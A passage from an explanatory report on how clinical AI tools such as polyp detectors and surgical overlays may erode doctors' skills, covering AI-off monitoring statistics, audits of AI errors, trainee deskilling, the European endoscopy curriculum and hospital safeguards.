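It is uncertain whether AI-free sessions preserve skill or only measure it. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later procedures without AI, but their unaided detection rate was still lower than before. If that fall was a real loss of skill, a few AI-free sessions a month are unlikely to prevent one. The Japanese doctors also split their work about equally between procedures with and without AI, but the stronger ones kept improving. Nobody has established how much unaided work is enough to preserve skill.

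### How many AI-off colonoscopies a unit needs

Suppose a unit's adenoma detection rate without AI is 28%, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 22%. If years of records have established the 28% figure precisely, the number of AI-off colonoscopies required is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is 0.28 and p₁ is 0.22. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall at 80%. The top of the fraction comes to about 1.51 and the bottom to 0.0036, so the unit needs about 420 colonoscopies. If it has to measure the earlier rate as well, it needs about 820 before and another 820 after. Changes in the kinds of patients it sees would make even these numbers too small.

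How long this takes depends on how many procedures each doctor does. Doctors in the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues averaged roughly 107 colonoscopies a year, though they may have done others outside the trial. The table applies to a unit that already knows its earlier rate.

| Who is monitored | Share of procedures with AI off | Time to reach 420 |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor, 107 colonoscopies a year | One in ten | About 39 years |
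| One doctor, 107 a year | All | About 4 years |
| One doctor, 500 a year | One in ten | About 8 years |
| Ten doctors, 107 a year each | One in ten | About 4 years |
| Ten doctors, 107 a year each | All | Under 5 months |

A unit can use the detection rate to monitor its doctors as a group, most quickly by turning the AI off for several months. Using the rate to detect a 6-point decline in a single doctor would take most of that doctor's career.

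Smaller samples can still reveal a large fall in a doctor's detection rate. In 100 procedures with the AI off, a doctor whose true rate is 28% will usually find adenomas in 19 to 37 patients, because of chance variation. The unit would have an 80% chance of noticing a fall only if the true rate dropped to about 16%. It could catch smaller falls by, for example, reviewing any doctor who finds adenomas in 22 patients or fewer. This would pick up a little over half of the doctors whose true rate had fallen to 22%, but also about 11% of those whose rate was still 28%. Because of these false alarms, a low count justifies watching some of the doctor's recordings together but not restricting their practice.

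AI-off procedures also have a drawback for patients. If AI raises detection by 4.9 percentage points, as in the veterans' study, doctors would find adenomas in about 21 fewer patients over 420 procedures without it. Hospitals would have to decide whether the information from these procedures justifies the lower detection rate, and whether to tell patients which kind of examination they are getting.

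A standard set of recordings avoids this drawback and needs fewer cases, because every doctor sees the same polyps. About 86 recordings with polyps would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share a doctor finds from 90% to 80%. But recordings test whether a doctor recognises a polyp, not whether they steer the endoscope well enough to expose it. Doctors who know they are being tested may also concentrate harder than they would at the end of a long day.

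### Learning from the AI's mistakes

Clinicians find it easier to doubt an AI system when they have seen its mistakes. According to AAMC, medical students at the University of Missouri may have to check an AI model's output to identify which parts are accurate and which are fabricated. A radiology department could do the same with its own software. A quality team would compare a sample of AI results with biopsies and later scans, then show staff the cancers the AI missed and the healthy tissue it flagged.

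Someone other than the clinician using the system needs to do this audit, because users can fail to notice that an AI is getting worse, as in the heart-sound experiment.

Hospitals could also use recordings or simulators to plant errors in the AI's output and see who catches them. Doing this during real care would be dangerous, because a false box might lead a doctor to remove healthy tissue and a deleted one might leave a polyp behind. Experiments have used planted errors to measure reliance on AI, but this doesn't show whether practising with them makes clinicians better at catching natural errors. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, published online in December 2025, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues found no study that had tested training in how to interact with AI, in endoscopy or any other field.

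### Turning the overlay off, keeping a record and working without it

Surgical teams can agree before an operation on when to turn off an overlay, because a surgeon who has to decide partway through may decide too late. For a navigation system accurate to 2 mm, a reasonable rule would be to stop using the overlay if the instrument's icon appears more than 2 mm from a landmark the surgeon is touching. Other triggers could be boxes that visibly lag behind the tissue they mark, a tracking marker that has moved, or an overlay that covers a structure close to where the surgeon is about to cut. Any member of the team should be able to ask for the overlay to be turned off, and an assistant should have the control within reach, since the surgeon's hands are busy. These rules are inferences from how the displays fail, and hospitals would need to test them in simulation before relying on them.

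A log makes it possible to learn from such events. It should include the display and registration records that investigators would want in the TruDi cases, along with the software version and the times when someone turned the overlay on or off. The manufacturer has to build in the logging, and the hospital has to decide who may see the log.

Greengrass argues that clinicians will leave their doubts and first impressions out of records that managers could later use to judge them, which would make the records useless for learning. But a hospital also has to investigate injuries and act when a doctor is unsafe. Keeping two sets of records would help. Investigators could see the device log, while clinicians would control the notes they make for their own learning. Lawyers might still demand both after an injury.

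Hospitals also need a plan for when the AI doesn't work. HFMA, an American association for healthcare finance staff, points out that every US hospital has backup generators and an emergency plan for power cuts, and argues that hospitals should have similar plans for losing access to AI. In *De-skilling, mis-skilling, never-skilling* (2026), Yvette Khozam, chief pharmacy information officer at two NHS trusts in Essex, notes that the NHS is checking whether its workforce is ready for AI, and asks whether staff are ready to work safely without it.

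Hospitals may find it as hard to keep enough staff to work without AI as to keep those staff skilled. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%. If a screening programme cut its staff to match and the AI then failed, each remaining radiologist would have about 79% more reading to do. The plan therefore has to specify which examinations the hospital will postpone and who will do the rest. It should also allow for a dip in performance in the first days without AI, as the chest CT study suggests.

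### Trainees who never learn, and trainees who learn the AI's errors

Vaishya and Vaish illustrate how never-skilling could happen with the example of a junior surgeon planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. Traditionally, the trainee reads the scan, examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then critiques. If software classifies the fracture and proposes a plan at the start, the trainee may become good at checking answers without learning to produce them.

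Greengrass explains this through illness scripts, which are clinicians' mental pictures of how a disease usually looks and develops. Clinicians form these scripts by comparing cases and working out what distinguishes them. If the AI does the comparing, the script may not form. The risk may be greatest in ambiguous cases, where trainees learn the most but also get the most help from the software.

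Mis-skilling means learning the AI's errors as if they were correct. If a polyp detector rarely marks a certain kind of flat growth, a trainee who has seen hundreds of these growths unmarked may come to think of them as normal bowel wall. Unlike a deskilled doctor, the trainee might feel entirely confident in that judgement.

Mis-skilling is particularly bad for oversight because the doctor then makes the same mistakes as the AI. Suppose the AI misses 100 of every 1,000 lesions. A doctor who finds 80 of those leaves 20 undetected. If the doctor has learned to miss what the AI misses and finds only 30, then 70 go undetected, even though the AI is as accurate as before. A test of the doctor's skill could also miss this problem if its correct answers came from the same AI, or from a teacher who had learned from it. The safest answers come from a source the AI did not influence, such as a pathologist's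 report on the tissue.

### The European endoscopy curriculum

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has produced one of the most detailed training plans for clinicians who use AI on live video. Mori and colleagues searched for evidence but found too few prospective studies to grade, so their 25-member task force wrote six statements of good practice instead. The task force, advisers and other members of the society voted on the statements anonymously in February 2025. All six reached the required 80% agreement in the first round.

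| Statement, in brief | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Clinicians using AI need basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| They need to understand basic AI concepts | 90% |
| Training should include practice with approved systems | 99% |
| Endoscopists should know about biases such as automation bias | 93% |
| Training should teach them not to rely only on AI for decisions | 97% |
| Units should monitor quality before, during and after introducing AI | 92% |

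The percentages reflect agreement among specialists and are not evidence that the measures work. Several authors, including Mori, have received fees from companies that sell endoscopy equipment or AI.

The curriculum covers under-reliance as well as over-reliance. It describes algorithm aversion, in which a doctor who has seen the software make a mistake ignores it even when it is right. The remedies include setting realistic expectations based on the data the developers used, and monitoring how the system performs in practice. To reduce automation bias, Mori and colleagues suggest fewer alarms on the screen, fewer false alarms and thorough training on the particular product. They acknowledge that no established way exists to eliminate any of these biases.

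The statement on monitoring is the most useful for detecting a loss of skill. Mori and colleagues add that a unit may need a period without AI to see how the system has affected doctors' skills, and may consider withdrawing it if it has unwanted effects. They do not say how long that period should be or how many procedures it should include. If it had to include 420 colonoscopies, a small unit could need most of a year to complete it.

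In their published reply *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) ask for measures beyond the adenoma detection rate, including how many false alarms occur and how many lesions appear between examinations. They also suggest simulations in which the AI and the trainee disagree, so that trainees can practise responding to uncertain predictions.

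### When trainees should start using AI

The curriculum makes no recommendation on whether trainees should have AI from the start or only after learning the basics, because the evidence is too limited.

The argument for waiting is that beginners have nothing to check the AI's answers against. Experienced surgeons can treat the AI as a second opinion, whereas trainees may start their reasoning from its answer. Lei and colleagues add that using AI too early could overload trainees with information or make them dependent on the software. AAMC also describes a Danish study in which the detection rate rose by more than 12% with AI for experienced endoscopists but did not improve significantly for inexperienced ones. If beginners gain little from AI, there is less reason to risk their training by introducing it early.

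Altal and colleagues, however, combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees and less-experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI, especially in the right side of the bowel. Trainees' patients have as much right to a good examination as anyone else's, and withholding the software could leave more of their adenomas undetected. But the trials did not show that AI increased the number of advanced adenomas trainees found, and the doctors taking part ranged from complete beginners to independent doctors who had done up to 2,000 procedures. Altal and colleagues say the priority now is to find out how trainees perform without AI after training.

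Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented individuals could account for the result. The comparison is too weak to justify the word "improves" in the paper's full title.

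Lei and colleagues suggest that early use might help because the boxes may teach trainees to inspect the bowel carefully. They compare AI with scope guides, which show how the endoscope is lying inside the patient. Trainees learned to combine that picture with what they felt and saw, and could adapt when it wasn't there. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a polyp detector, unlike a scope guide, does part of the searching, which is the skill the trainee is there to learn.

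People discussing trainees and AI can also confuse different kinds of software. The AMA's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* reports that most American trainees use AI for administrative work or to test their ideas, and that very few want a quick answer. Software that writes letters could leave them more time to learn, but that doesn't show whether they should use software that draws boxes on live video.

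One compromise would be to show the AI's boxes only to the supervisor. The trainee would search the plain video while the supervisor watched a second screen with the AI on and pointed out any polyp the trainee was about to miss. The patient would benefit from the AI, and the trainee would still have to search. This needs a trial, because a trainee could come to depend on the supervisor's prompts instead.

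### Practising in simulation

In a simulator, an instructor can turn the AI off, make it give wrong answers or make it freeze as often as the lesson requires. An ordinary screen is usually enough for practising diagnosis from scans or endoscopy video. AR and VR are more useful for errors that involve spatial relationships or teamwork.

An instructor could use AR to place an overlay 8 mm from its correct position on a model head and see whether the surgeon checks it against a landmark before moving the instrument. In VR, a team could rehearse a navigation failure halfway through an operation, including who notices, who tells the others and who fetches the ordinary scans. These drills would resemble existing experiments with planted errors, but their value would depend on whether people behaved the same way afterwards with a real patient.

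The evidence that skills learned in VR transfer to practice is mixed. *Focus on the Experts* (Atoum, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which VR taught transferable skills, but notes that some multi-user VR programs lack realism and that too few studies have examined how well the skills carry over to real surgery. Practising diagnosis in a headset also takes some familiarity with the device. *A Local Training Program to Increase Awareness of Emerging Extended Reality Technologies* (Rees-Lee, 2025) reports on 21 questionnaires from staff who attended introductory sessions at an NHS trust in Devon. Ten of the 21 had never used VR or AR before. Afterwards, all respondents said they knew more about the trust's digital projects, and most felt more confident with the equipment. The sessions did not test clinical skill, but they suggest that a hospital should let people get used to the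 headset before assessing them, because a poor score may otherwise reflect trouble with the controls.

Atoum and colleagues studied a different use of AR, where the overlay comes from a human expert. They showed 18 surgical trainees and medical students a two-minute video of a search for kidney stones in a model. A yellow ball on the endoscope picture showed where an expert surgeon, recorded wearing a HoloLens headset, was looking. The participants then sketched the system they would like. They wanted to follow the expert's gaze during real operations, receive interactive guidance in real time, and get more practice at relating the flat picture to three-dimensional anatomy.

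The study recorded what trainees preferred and did not test whether they found more stones. None of them had trained with AR before. Sharing an expert's gaze could teach trainees where to search, a skill they might stop learning if an AI box showed them. But a trainee could also just follow the ball, as one might follow a box. A proper test would remove the ball and check whether the trainee still looked in the right places.

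### What American hospitals said about safeguards in 2026

Many hospital leaders discussed these risks in 2026, but the safeguards they described in most detail concern which AI a hospital buys. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee covering technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. It had rejected 17 proposed uses of AI by July. It also dropped a company selling software that writes up consultations, because the company couldn't meet its requirements on patient data. A committee that can reject products is valuable, but rejecting one over data doesn't show whether doctors can still work without the products it accepts.

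The chief medical information officer at Ochsner Health in Louisiana told the American Medical Association that dedicated committees can stop staff from using unapproved tools. A hospital can't measure how software affects its doctors' skills if it doesn't know they are using it.

Banner Health's president of academic delivery warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that the health system scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. This check could prevent some never-skilling (trainees failing to acquire a skill because they rely on AI), but hospitals would need to test trainees later without AI to know whether it had.

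Outside organisations are pressing hospitals to do more. The safety organisation ECRI, which says AI should not replace clinical judgement, made AI in diagnosis its leading patient safety concern for 2026, according to AHA's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026). Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026) describes a brief the American Medical Association published in November, which gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. That division suits the measures above, since a doctor can record a first impression but can't build a log or schedule an AI-off list alone.

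Leaders disagree about how much of the old skill is worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health says that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI isn't there, and asks which skills clinicians need to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, is less concerned. Chehade once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

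Chehade's example shows that a skill can safely become less important, but only once the technology can handle the emergencies that used to require it. Before then, some patients still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen. Polyp detectors still miss lesions, so they have not reached that stage.
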